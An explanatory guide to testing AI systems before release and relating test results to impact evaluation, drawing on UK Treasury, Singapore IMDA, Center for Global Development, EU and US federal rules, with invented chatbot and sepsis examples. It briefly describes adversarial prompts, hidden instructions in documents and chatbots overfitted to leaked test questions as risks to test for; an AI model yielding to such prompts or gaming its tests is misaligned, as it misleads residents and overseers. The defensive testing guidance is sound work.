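# Testing an AI system's outputs before roll-out, and using the results in impact evaluation

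## What output testing shows and what impact evaluation shows

Governments, health services, charities and firms use AI systems to answer public enquiries, summarise documents, flag suspicious applications and identify patients who need attention. In output testing, which usually happens before a system goes live, developers run early versions on sample inputs and check the outputs for quality and any signs of bias or risk. Impact evaluation is a separate study of what changed for people or services because the system came into use. Different professions do the two jobs, mostly at different times, but each needs the other's results. Evaluators who find no effect will want to know whether the system was giving good answers, and developers need to know whether answers that scored well in testing helped anyone.

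### Models, systems, outputs and outcomes

A chatbot on a city council's website might advise residents on help with their rent. It is built on a model, in this case a large language model, which is software that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more of it. Residents use a system made up of the model, the council's instructions to it, the web pages that supply its facts, the filters that block certain questions or answers, and the chat window. A change to any part other than the model can still change the answers.

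The errors that matter also differ between model and system. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a note from Singapore's AI safety institute, uses the example of hallucination, in which an AI confidently states something false. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy. A council can learn little from a supplier's score for the first kind of error about how often it will encounter the second.

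Each answer the chatbot gives is an output. An outcome is a change for residents or for the council, such as more eligible people claiming help or fewer of them having to phone. Evaluators use "output" a little differently. They work from a theory of change, a written account of how an intervention should lead to results, with its assumptions and risks. In HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, the outputs in a theory of change are whatever the intervention delivers or produces, and outcomes and long-term impacts follow from them. A supplement, HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), includes a hypothetical website chatbot whose outputs are the number of conversations and the number of issues resolved. A tester would mean the text of the answers, so a tester and an evaluator could both report that "outputs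 improved" and mean different things.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

The UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of testing specialists from several departments, has tried to standardise its terms. Its framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), by its chair Mibin Boban, defines testing as checks on the whole system, including its infrastructure, data flows, connections to other software and user interface. Evaluation means checks on the model against agreed qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Assurance is the confidence that testing and evaluation together give decision-makers that a system is safe, fair and accountable.

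Boban also draws a second distinction, in which testing generates evidence and evaluation interprets it in context. This does not quite match the first. For example, checking whether the chat window can handle a thousand simultaneous users produces evidence that somebody has to interpret, but it has little to do with the quality of the model. Readers of a government test report should check which distinction it uses.

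The framework also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which confirms that it suits its intended use in real conditions. Validation comes closest to impact evaluation because it can include trials in which users attempt a task with the system's help. But a finding that nine in ten users completed the task doesn't show how many would have completed it without the system.

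*The London Convening*, from the Center for Global Development, explains that technologists use "evaluation" to mean testing a model's performance and safety, while economists use it to mean studying whether AI improves literacy, crop yields or income. A minister who hears that a chatbot had "a positive evaluation" could take it either way. The Center, a think tank in Washington, brought 30 experts together in December 2025 partly to agree on a common vocabulary.

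HM Treasury avoids the problem in its AI guidance by defining what the guidance covers. It describes impact evaluation as the systematic assessment of an intervention's outcomes, to establish whether, how far, how and why it had its intended impacts. The guidance does not cover technical benchmarks or the assessment of training data or model design, though HM Treasury calls that work crucial for showing that a system is effective and safe.

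### What would have happened anyway

Suppose calls to the council's phone line fall by 15 per cent in the three months after the chatbot's launch. The chatbot may be the reason, but the annual rush of calls about rent rises may also have just ended, or the council may have rewritten its web pages in the same month. HM Treasury lists broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias among the other possible influences on an outcome. Selection bias would arise here if the residents who chose the chatbot were already more comfortable with official forms than those who phoned.

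To separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that directly, so evaluators use a stand-in, such as a similar city with no chatbot. If calls there fell by 14 per cent over the same months, the best estimate of the chatbot's effect is a fall of one percentage point.

The most reliable stand-in comes from a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access at random. The two groups differ, on average, only in their access, so a later gap in outcomes must come from the system or from luck, and a large enough sample keeps the effect of luck small. HM Treasury wants evaluators of AI to consider this option first, because a digital service makes it easy to control who can use what and when. Where randomisation is impossible, quasi-experimental methods use statistics to construct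 a comparison group, as with the second city. In theory-based methods, evaluators gather many kinds of evidence on each step of the theory of change and judge whether the intervention contributed to the result. These methods can explain how and for whom something worked, but they don't give a precise figure for the size of the effect.

In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues describe an impact evaluation of Letrus, a platform that gives school students AI feedback on their essays. In this randomised trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, students who used Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests than students who did not. An output test could have measured the accuracy of the feedback, but not its effect on test scores.

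Some invented figures for the council's chatbot show how far the two kinds of result can part. Imagine that 1,000 residents who qualify for help with rent ask the chatbot whether to apply. It gives 950 of them the right answer, the same 95 per cent that it scored in testing, where the council had set a pass mark of 90. To keep the sum simple, assume that everyone with the right answer claims and everyone with a wrong answer gives up. The impact on claims is then

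impact = claims with the chatbot − claims without it = 950 − claims without it.

The chatbot's effect depends on what these residents would have done without it, even though the system and its score are the same in each case. If they would have phoned advisers who get such questions right 97 per cent of the time, 970 would have claimed, so the chatbot has cost 20 people their money. If they would have read the council's web page and 950 would have claimed, it has made no difference to the number of claims. If the phone line was so busy that only 600 would have got through and claimed, it has helped 350 more people to claim.

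The results also depend on the simplifying assumption. In the last case, if half of the residents who get the right answer abandon the form, which an adviser would have filled in with them, claims drop to 475 and a gain of 350 becomes a loss of 125. Residents may also ask worse questions than testers do. Someone who forgets to mention a partner's income can receive an answer that is correct for the question they typed but wrong for their household. Such gaps also occur in practice. Abrol and colleagues point to research in which overreliance on AI harmed students' learning.

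### The Treasury's delivery sequence

HM Treasury's AI guidance, first published in December 2024 and updated in July 2025, sets out a typical life cycle in four stages, with evaluation at each stage after the first.

The first stage covers development and what the guidance calls assurance exercises. The team checks early versions for output quality and for potential biases and risks, and some of these checks continue after release. For the chatbot, advisers might mark its answers to a fixed set of questions while other staff try to get it to give dangerous advice.

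Small-scale testing comes next, often with the organisation's own staff. The impact evaluators and the developers draft a theory of change and use it to design a controlled trial with a small group of users. Council advisers might use the chatbot at their desks for a month before any resident sees it. The third stage is a larger pilot with a wider group, such as the residents of two districts. Evaluators use rapid methods, collecting and analysing data at the same time so that the team gets results while it can still act on them. The fourth stage is full roll-out, normally followed by a comprehensive study of medium-term and long-term outcomes.

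The studies in the second and third stages are formative, meaning that evaluators use them to improve the system, refine the theory of change and inform the decision on whether to go further. The study after full roll-out is summative, meaning that it assesses what the intervention achieved. HM Treasury expects evaluators to repeat this study if the system or its context changes substantially, which is likely with AI. Formative findings may not hold at a larger scale, at a later date or in other settings, so evaluators should consider each of these before relying on a good pilot result. They should also report which model the system used.

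The four stages are best read as the order in which results arrive, and all four should be planned at the start. Evaluators need a baseline, a record of how things stood before the system was introduced. If they join only after the early tests, as a literal reading of the first two stages suggests, and the team is moving fast, it may be too late to collect one. HM Treasury therefore urges departments to plan the evaluation as early as possible.

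The 2026 update to HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book* left the sequence unchanged. According to the change log for *The Magenta Book* (2026), the department replaced the main volume and its methods annex on 14 May and added two annexes, but did not replace the AI guidance. The new main volume's section on AI covers how evaluators may use AI tools in their own work. For evaluating AI interventions, HM Treasury refers readers to the existing guidance.

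One of the new annexes, HM Treasury's *Test and Learn* (2026), is relevant to the middle stages. It describes a way of developing policy through small trials and quick revisions, and separates this exploratory work from summative evaluation. Before a trial begins, teams must write down their theory of change, their riskiest assumptions and their criteria for a decision. They must also document every later change to the intervention. This rule suits AI systems well because a team that adjusts its chatbot every week can easily lose track of which version produced a given result.

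### The four levels of the Generative AI Evaluation Playbook

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) is for charities and funders in low- and middle-income countries. It expands Abrol and colleagues' framework, and the 30 experts at the London meeting worked over a draft. The playbook sorts evaluation into four levels, each with a lead profession and a minimum that even a small organisation should meet.

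| Level | Question | Who leads | Core of the minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | AI and machine-learning engineers, with subject experts | Expert review of answers to a small test set, with thresholds for release and at least one safety measure |
| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Product managers | Automatic records of who uses it once and who comes back, and a trial of improvements |
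| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | User researchers and behavioural scientists | One measure of behaviour, a brief self-report and an early warning sign of harm |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve development outcomes? | Economists, policy researchers and other social scientists, ideally with independent evaluators | A study with a counterfactual and a large enough sample, control over versions, and cost data |

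The name of the first level, model evaluation, is misleading because the Center for Global Development defines the thing being evaluated as the full collection of data, models and software that turns inputs into outputs. The UK testers call that a system. The Playbook's model evaluation therefore covers much of what Boban calls testing.

The larger difference is that the Treasury's stages are ordered by how many people the system reaches, and the Playbook's levels by the kind of result a team measures. A single pilot can produce results at all four levels, and level 1 checks continue long after full roll-out. The Playbook gives usage and changes in behaviour their own levels, each with a profession responsible for it, while the Treasury includes them only as steps in the theory of change. Measuring usage separately is useful to the council, which could learn from usage records within weeks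 that hardly anyone returns to the chatbot, before it pays for a trial. The Treasury's scheme is less strict about impact evaluation. It accepts theory-based methods, while the Playbook's minimum at level 4 requires a counterfactual, which a council with one website and a simultaneous redesign may struggle to construct.

Specialists also disagree about the order of the levels. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to see level 1 results before they demand an impact study, because unreliable AI is unlikely to improve anyone's health or income. Funders should then expect evidence on usage and behaviour. IDinsight, a research organisation and one of the Playbook's publishers, has proposed a more circular route in *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*. Teams first make sure that the model and product work, then run an impact evaluation for a baseline estimate of the effect.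 They then improve the product through A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions, and run another full impact evaluation once enough has changed.

The dispute is about how well early signals predict final outcomes. The Center for Global Development accepts that no single measure from the lower levels can do this reliably, though a combination of several may serve as a proxy. That favours IDinsight's order for a product that already works and has regular users, because the team can check its proxies against the results of an early impact study. For a chatbot that still gets basic questions wrong, the same study would be an expensive way to measure a version the team plans to replace.

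### Who does what

British government also divides the work between testing and evaluation. Data scientists and test engineers produce the test evidence, and in Boban's framework senior officials use it to decide whether a system goes live. Economists, statisticians, social researchers and other specialist analysts usually design the impact evaluation, and HM Treasury notes that departments often contract out the fieldwork and analysis to independent specialists. Contracting out helps credibility, but it can also put the evaluators in a different organisation from the people who know how the system fails.

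The council's testers can tell the evaluators how often each version of the chatbot wrongly tells residents that they do not qualify. That error rate is evidence about an assumption in the evaluators' theory of change, that residents receive accurate advice. The evaluators are better placed to judge that this error harms a resident far more than a clumsy sentence does, and so to advise the testers on which errors to count most heavily. Under the Center for Global Development scheme, the engineers must also keep the system to one frozen version, or a small number of recorded versions, from the start of a trial until the evaluators have their result.

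## Choosing what to test and setting the pass marks

A team preparing to release a chatbot can think of far more tests than it has time to run. To choose among them, it has to work out what people will use the chatbot for, what could go wrong and how much each failure would matter. It also has to decide what score is good enough, and should do so before seeing any results.

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has published a voluntary guide to these choices, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It covers systems built on large language models, such as those that answer questions or summarise documents, and draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in testing real products.

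### From intended use to a list of risks

IMDA starts from the five risks that it considers most common in such systems. The examples here apply them to the council's chatbot.

| Risk | What it means | How the council's chatbot might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The output is wrong or made up | It describes a grant that closed last year |
| Bias in decision making | Recommendations are systematically unfair to some groups | It steers people with foreign-sounding names away from applying |
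| Undesirable content | The output is harmful, illegal or against the organisation's policies | It insults a resident who swears at it |
| Data leakage | The output reveals sensitive information | It mentions another tenant's claim |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Users can override the safety mechanisms with crafted text | A resident talks it into promising a payment |

Few systems face all five risks to the same degree. IMDA uses the example of a medical chatbot for a health provider's staff to show how a team might narrow the list. The team first writes down the chatbot's common uses, which are summarising a patient's medical history and giving triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind). It then checks each use against the five risks. A summary could leave out a key condition or invent one. Triage advice could be based on misread symptoms, or could recommend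 a lower level of care for some demographic groups, so the team lists both inaccuracy and bias. Finally, the team asks whether each risk is material, which usually means that a bad output could break the law, damage the organisation's reputation or affect people's safety or life chances.

IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts may matter less for this chatbot because only staff use it. This slightly understates the risk for a system that reads medical records, since a receptionist may have no right to see what a consultant can. But IMDA also recommends a few simple tests for risks that a team considers immaterial, and those might catch this kind of leak.

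A team can choose what to test in two ways. In what IMDA calls structured down-selection, it takes a comprehensive catalogue of AI risks, often one mapped to regulations, and rates how important each risk is for the planned use. In the bottom-up approach, it starts with what matters to the organisation and the people the system affects, and considers regulations later. IMDA finds that structured down-selection gives more comfort when the stakes are high, while the bottom-up approach is often faster but may leave the team with more to explain afterwards.

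Consulting the people affected and using a risk catalogue also tend to miss different things. Residents could tell the council that its chatbot is useless to anyone who doesn't know the official name of their benefit, a problem few risk catalogues list. They are unlikely to mention that somebody could hide instructions to the chatbot in a document it reads. IMDA accepts that teams can combine the routes. For a public service, it seems sensible to talk to the people affected first, then check a catalogue for risks they could not have known about.

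CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, did not know where to begin testing. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it listed the software's uses and asked what would make clients and auditors lose trust in it. It ranked wrong emissions figures as the main risk, followed by people manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions and by leaks of customers' data. Offensive language was not among the risks it listed, so starting with a general test for toxic content would have misdirected its effort.

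### Rating severity and likelihood

Teams that want finer distinctions can rate each risk by how bad the failure would be and how likely it is. IMDA's list of factors that make a failure more severe includes a high-stakes field such as health, vulnerable people among those affected, use by the public, and connections to other systems through which a fault could spread. The people harmed may never use the system themselves, as when a doctor's diagnostic tool makes a mistake that harms a patient.

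Likelihood rises when a system accepts free text, handles complicated tasks or acts without a person checking. It can also rise if developers have fine-tuned the model (trained it further for their own purpose), because this can weaken its original safeguards. A human check lowers the likelihood only if the checker has time to do it properly. IMDA warns that a high volume of outputs leads to tired reviewers and automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine suggests. A nurse may catch most of the bad triage recommendations when reviewing ten a day, but probably not when reviewing 300.

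For the medical chatbot, a team might rate "sends an emergency patient to the routine queue" as high in severity and low in likelihood, and "writes a clumsy summary" as low in severity and high in likelihood. Many risk registers multiply the two ratings, which could give both failures the same score. The queue error should still get more of the testing, because it could kill a patient, which is worse than any number of clumsy summaries.

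The ratings then determine how much testing each risk gets. IMDA distinguishes between the breadth and depth of testing. Breadth is the range of topics, users and question types that the tests cover, while depth comes from finer variations on each topic, unusual cases and repeated runs. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so IMDA advises teams to look at the worst score across runs as well as the average. If money is short, a team can run all the tests once and repeat only the questions that produced borderline answers.

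The UK's cross-government testers make a similar recommendation in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. A system that could endanger lives or decide someone's legal position may need an outside audit before release, while a tool that corrects typing errors needs only light checks. Even light checks should touch on every relevant quality, and no system should go live without adequate testing.

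### Where a pass mark comes from

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all systems, because an invented fact does little harm in a poetry generator but a great deal in an immigration screening tool. Each organisation therefore has to set its own, starting with any limits it cannot relax, which IMDA calls hard gates. Some come from regulation, such as a rule that a fraud detection system must be 95 per cent accurate. Others come from the severity of the harm. For illegal content or dangerous answers about self-harm, IMDA allows no failures in the test. A system that passes has handled the known cases in the test but may still fail on others.

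An average score can hide these failures. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and its default pass mark is 95 per cent safe responses. An agency that ran every prompt once could pass with 80 unsafe answers. The service's developers accept some failures because most users are not attackers and no system resists every attack. However, they require any failure that could mislead citizens or give them harmful specialist advice to be investigated, whatever the overall score.

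Where no absolute limit exists, a team can set the pass mark by comparison. For a public service, current human performance is usually the most informative comparison. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect a system that takes over a person's task to do it at least as well. The council's pass mark of 90 per cent would look too low if its advisers get 97 per cent of such questions right. But if many callers never reach an adviser, 97 per cent overstates what residents receive now, and it is fairer to compare the chatbot with the whole phone service, including unanswered calls. Either way, the council needs to test its advisers on the same questions as the chatbot, which few organisations will have done before.

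IMDA also suggests comparing a system with similar products, its own previous version and the underlying model. The last two comparisons help show whether something has got worse, but a new version can be better than the previous one and still perform poorly.

### When missed cases and false alarms have different costs

Many systems give each case a score and flag those above a cut-off for staff to look at. This cut-off is easy to confuse with the pass mark, which is the standard the system must meet before release. The team needs to choose the cut-off first because the number of errors depends on it.

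Suppose that a hospital tests a system on the records of 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case is a patient with sepsis whom the system did not flag, and a false alarm is a flagged patient without it. The hospital takes one false alarm as its unit of cost, so

total cost = (cost of one missed case × missed cases) + false alarms.

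The figures below are invented. The last three columns give the total if a missed case counts as much as 50, 10 or 2 false alarms.

| Flag patients who score at least | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost at 50 | Total cost at 10 | Total cost at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 300 | **550** | 350 | 310 |
| 50 | 15 | 100 | 850 | **250** | 130 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 1,520 | 320 | **80** |

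The cut-off that does the least total harm is different in each column. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 20 finds ten more patients with sepsis but causes 200 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case does more harm than 20 false alarms. That is easy to believe for sepsis, because a false alarm may mean only a blood test and some of a nurse's time. For a welfare department whose fraud detection system had the same error counts, the highest cut-off might be the right one, because a false alarm could stop an honest family's payments, while a missed case loses money that the department may later recover.

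If the score is a reliable probability, the team can calculate the cut-off directly. Call the probability that a patient has sepsis *p*, the cost of a missed case *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag anyone whose risk is above about 2 per cent. If a missed case is only twice as bad, the cut-off rises to 33 per cent.

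The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor pass mark here. At a cut-off of 80, the system classifies 950 of the 1,000 patients correctly, or 95 per cent, but a system that never flagged anybody would get the same score. A better rule would set a mark for each kind of error, such as at most five missed cases in 50 and at most 300 false alarms. The second mark should reflect how many alerts the nurses can handle, because staff who get too many will start to ignore them.

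A sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of health records software, had passed its internal benchmarks. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an outside team checked the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in 2021 and found that it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. It therefore did badly on both missed cases and false alarms. Epic later revised the model.

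Hospitals often adjust a cut-off after installation, and this can matter as much as a change of model. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a "flip rate" to measure how far the set of flagged patients changed when they moved the cut-off. It reached 49 per cent on records of 99,492 diabetes cases from American hospitals. A hospital may therefore learn little about one cut-off from test results for another, so the version record (the dated log of what was in use) should include the cut-off.

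### Why the marks come first

IMDA advises organisations to set their pass marks before testing, partly because it makes them think about which failures they could accept and partly to prevent "moving goalposts". Suppose the council's chatbot scores 87 per cent against a pass mark of 90. The team has worked on it for a year and the launch date is public, so they could easily find reasons to accept 87. The same score would have been a fair pass if the team had set the mark at 85 before testing and given reasons for it.

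Another reason is that if a team measures ten things and then decides which count, a few will usually look good by chance. Similarly, a hospital that tries dozens of cut-offs on one set of records and reports the best will tend to get a worse result on new patients. It should choose the cut-off on one set of records and test it on another.

IMDA allows an organisation to revise a mark afterwards. It may tighten the mark if the harms turn out worse than expected, or lower it if, for instance, a new check later in the process will catch the errors. IMDA also accepts a quick trial on part of the test set as a basis for the mark when nothing else is available. Both are reasonable, but they bring back some of the temptation that setting the mark early was meant to remove. The team can guard against this by recording the old mark, the new one, the reason for the change and who approved it, then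 testing on questions nobody has used yet. If it runs a quick trial, it should leave the sampled questions out of the final test.

In the UK framework, teams document their targets at the planning stage, including the maximum acceptable error rate and the response time. A plan should also cover results that are too close to the pass mark to be a clear pass or fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues compare scores with preset thresholds and give a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If the plan doesn't specify what follows an inconclusive verdict, a team in a hurry will probably treat it as a pass.

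### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to set pass marks before testing a high-risk system. Providers are the organisations that develop such a system or put their name to it, and they carry most of the Act's duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, they must test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, so the provider chooses the mark. After release, the provider must run a monitoring system that collects performance data, and the organisation using the AI system must monitor it and report serious problems.

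These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to National Law Review (2026), the first group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second includes medical devices. The same article warns firms not to treat the delay as a general pause, since it affects only parts of the Act.

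American federal agencies already have testing duties under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21. This memo comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies are run. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as a person's civil rights, health, job or access to government services. Elements of the intelligence community are exempt from these rules.

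Before an agency puts a high-impact use into operation, OMB requires tests that reflect the results expected in the real world, but it sets no pass marks. An agency that cannot see inside a supplier's product must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and observing the answers. The agency must also complete an AI impact assessment before release. This is a forecast rather than an impact evaluation, and it covers the benefits compared with the existing process, the costs and the possible harm to privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from outside the development team comments on it, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After release, the agency must monitor the system for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.

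OMB gave agencies a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, after which they had to stop any high-impact use that fell short. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for its 90 high-impact uses in operation and withdrawn four others from use. Other agencies, including the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in agencies' inventories for 2025, 12.3 per cent of the total. More than 85 per cent of those in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. People outside an agency can't tell from a blank field whether it skipped the test or only failed to report it.

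Britain has no equivalent list of high-risk systems. Public bodies in England, Scotland and Wales are subject to the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which applies to their work whether or not it involves AI. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Act does not mention testing, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its trials of live facial recognition. The breach occurred because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it held that the force still had to check and that the supplier's commercial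 secrecy did not excuse the failure to do so.

The duty also continues after release. If residents' complaints later suggested that a chatbot was failing disabled people, a council could not rely on its supplier's assurances or on one check at launch. How much checking counts as due regard depends on how relevant equality is to the task, so the law allows lighter tests for minor tools.

### The burden on low-risk tools

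An agency that applied the full set of duties to every spelling checker would have less time to test the systems that can hurt people. In M-25-21, OMB asks for risk management in proportion to the risk. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB acknowledges that individual reports on every piece of off-the-shelf software containing AI would be "impracticable", though agencies must still report each high-impact use. European lawmakers responded to similar concerns. Besides the delay, the Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

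OMB also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. Agencies should still apply the practices where they can, and let people opt in or out where possible. The exemption makes early trials easier, but evaluators should not assume that a system in an American pilot has been through the full tests.

The harder question is who decides that a tool is low-risk. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies in August 2026 that most AI in recruitment is not high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that this generally includes tools that help evaluate individual applicants. OPM argues that a decision rests on the official's judgement when the official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work. Its chief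 information officer, Adam Starr, called agencies that had assumed otherwise "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the testing rules.

Anex-Ries's argument is stronger. Human review affects how likely a bad output is to do damage, which is how IMDA treats it, but it doesn't make a wrongly rejected application less serious. OMB also allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. And OPM's reasoning depends on the review being independent, which is hard for a recruiter who has to read 400 AI summaries by the end of the week. An agency could test whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, but the classification removes the requirement to do so.

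Agencies were reasoning in this way before OPM's advice. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that in their 2025 inventories, agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although the uses fell in categories that OMB presumes to be. Many justified this by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover more harmless tools, so it would need lighter requirements for the lowest-impact uses. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general called for better classification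 in September.

Agencies have had little need for formal waivers because they can reclassify a system instead. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can waive a testing duty for a specific system, but only with a written finding that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. One, at the Department of Energy, excused a document search tool from independent review.

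The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive, in effect since September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Critics quoted in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) object that such a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's requirements for yearly renewal and public summaries should still apply when the department waives testing of high-impact systems. They don't apply to waivers of requirements that exist only in the department's directive.

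## Building a test set and scoring the outputs

Once a team has chosen which risks to test for and set its pass marks, it needs a test set, also called a golden dataset. This is a fixed collection of questions, each with a reference answer or criteria for marking answers fairly. The team puts the same questions to every version of the system so that it can see whether a change has helped.

### Where the questions come from

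Real queries are the best guide to what people ask and how they phrase it. Before launch the council has no chatbot logs, but it has emails, notes of phone calls and website searches. It should remove personal details before using these records in the test set. The records leave out residents who gave up before reaching anyone.

The council's advisers can fill some of the gaps because they know which cases are rare but serious, such as a tenant who faces eviction tomorrow. They can also write pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) calls these hard negatives. For example, "Can I claim if my partner moves in?" and "Can I claim if my partner moves out?" differ by one word, and a chatbot that relies on surface wording may treat them as the same question.

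A language model can write more questions from the council's own web pages. IMDA suggests using synthetic cases like these where good data is hard to find. They take little effort to produce, and the team knows which page each answer came from. But questions written from a page tend to use its wording, so the chatbot will find the right page more easily than it would for a resident who asks about "rent money". Advisers should check the questions and reword some.

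The test set should also include flawed inputs like those the system will receive in real use. The testing firm Resaro used 400 samples to check a tool that summarises money-laundering alerts for the Singaporean company Tookitaki. IMDA reports that 100 of them contained realistic errors, such as missing values and inconsistent numbers.

If eviction makes up 2 per cent of enquiries and the council samples questions in proportion to demand, only two questions in 100 will be about eviction, which is too few to assess the system's answers on that topic. The council can add more eviction questions, but the overall score will then not estimate the share of residents who get a good answer unless it is weighted back to actual demand. The council should apply that weighting and report the eviction score separately.

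The Center for Global Development sets a minimum of 30 to 50 test items representing the main kinds of user interaction. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. The Center's minimum applies to a whole product, so a chatbot that covers six benefits would meet that minimum with 50 questions. IMDA's advice, applied to each benefit, would require at least 180 to 300. The smaller set is enough to find glaring faults, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since each question in a set of 30 changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

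### Agreeing the reference answers

Somebody has to decide what a good answer to each question contains. A sound method is for two advisers to answer separately, compare their answers and settle any differences with a third person. They should record the web page that supports the answer and the date they checked it. Disagreements are useful because if two advisers read a rule differently, the web page is probably unclear and likely to cause errors in the chatbot's answers too.

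For free text, the reference answer can be a list of the facts an answer must include and the errors that would fail it. This is easier to mark against than a model paragraph. For some questions, the right response is a refusal or a request for more detail. If a resident asks "How much will I get?" without giving an income, the reference answer should require the chatbot to ask for it.

A team that generates questions from its own documents also gets draft reference answers. IMDA warns that another document may answer the question equally well, in which case a tester could wrongly penalise the system for finding it.

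### Stale sets and leaked questions

Reference answers go out of date. If benefit rates change every April, a chatbot that gives the new rate will fail a test that still uses the old one. The council should review the answers whenever a rule changes, and add questions as residents' concerns change.

A test set also loses its value if the answers leak into development. For example, a model may have seen a public test set on the web during training and memorised the answers, so private questions are safer. The risk applies to shared resources such as CitizenQuery-UK, a set of public-service questions for testing language models. The Open Data Institute (ODI) is releasing its code and data so that anyone can run the tests, and plans to refresh the set regularly. Teams can check for memorisation by rewording the questions to see if the score falls, or by asking the model to recite the questions.

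More commonly, the test questions leak through the developers. If they adjust the chatbot's instructions until it passes the same 100 questions, they may improve its answers to those questions and no others. A team can avoid this by keeping two sets, one for daily development and one that developers don't see until the final test. Failures reported by users belong in the development set. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds digital services for the British government, has a related rule for its chatbot. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) rules out ad hoc fixes for specific queries, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them.

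### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Some outputs are either right or wrong. Suppose the council consults residents on a new cycle lane and uses an AI tool to find the responses that mention parking. The tool and a member of staff each label the same 200 responses, and the council treats the staff member's labels as correct. The figures are invented.

| | Staff: mentions parking | Staff: doesn't mention it | Total |
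|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: mentions parking | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Tool: doesn't mention it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

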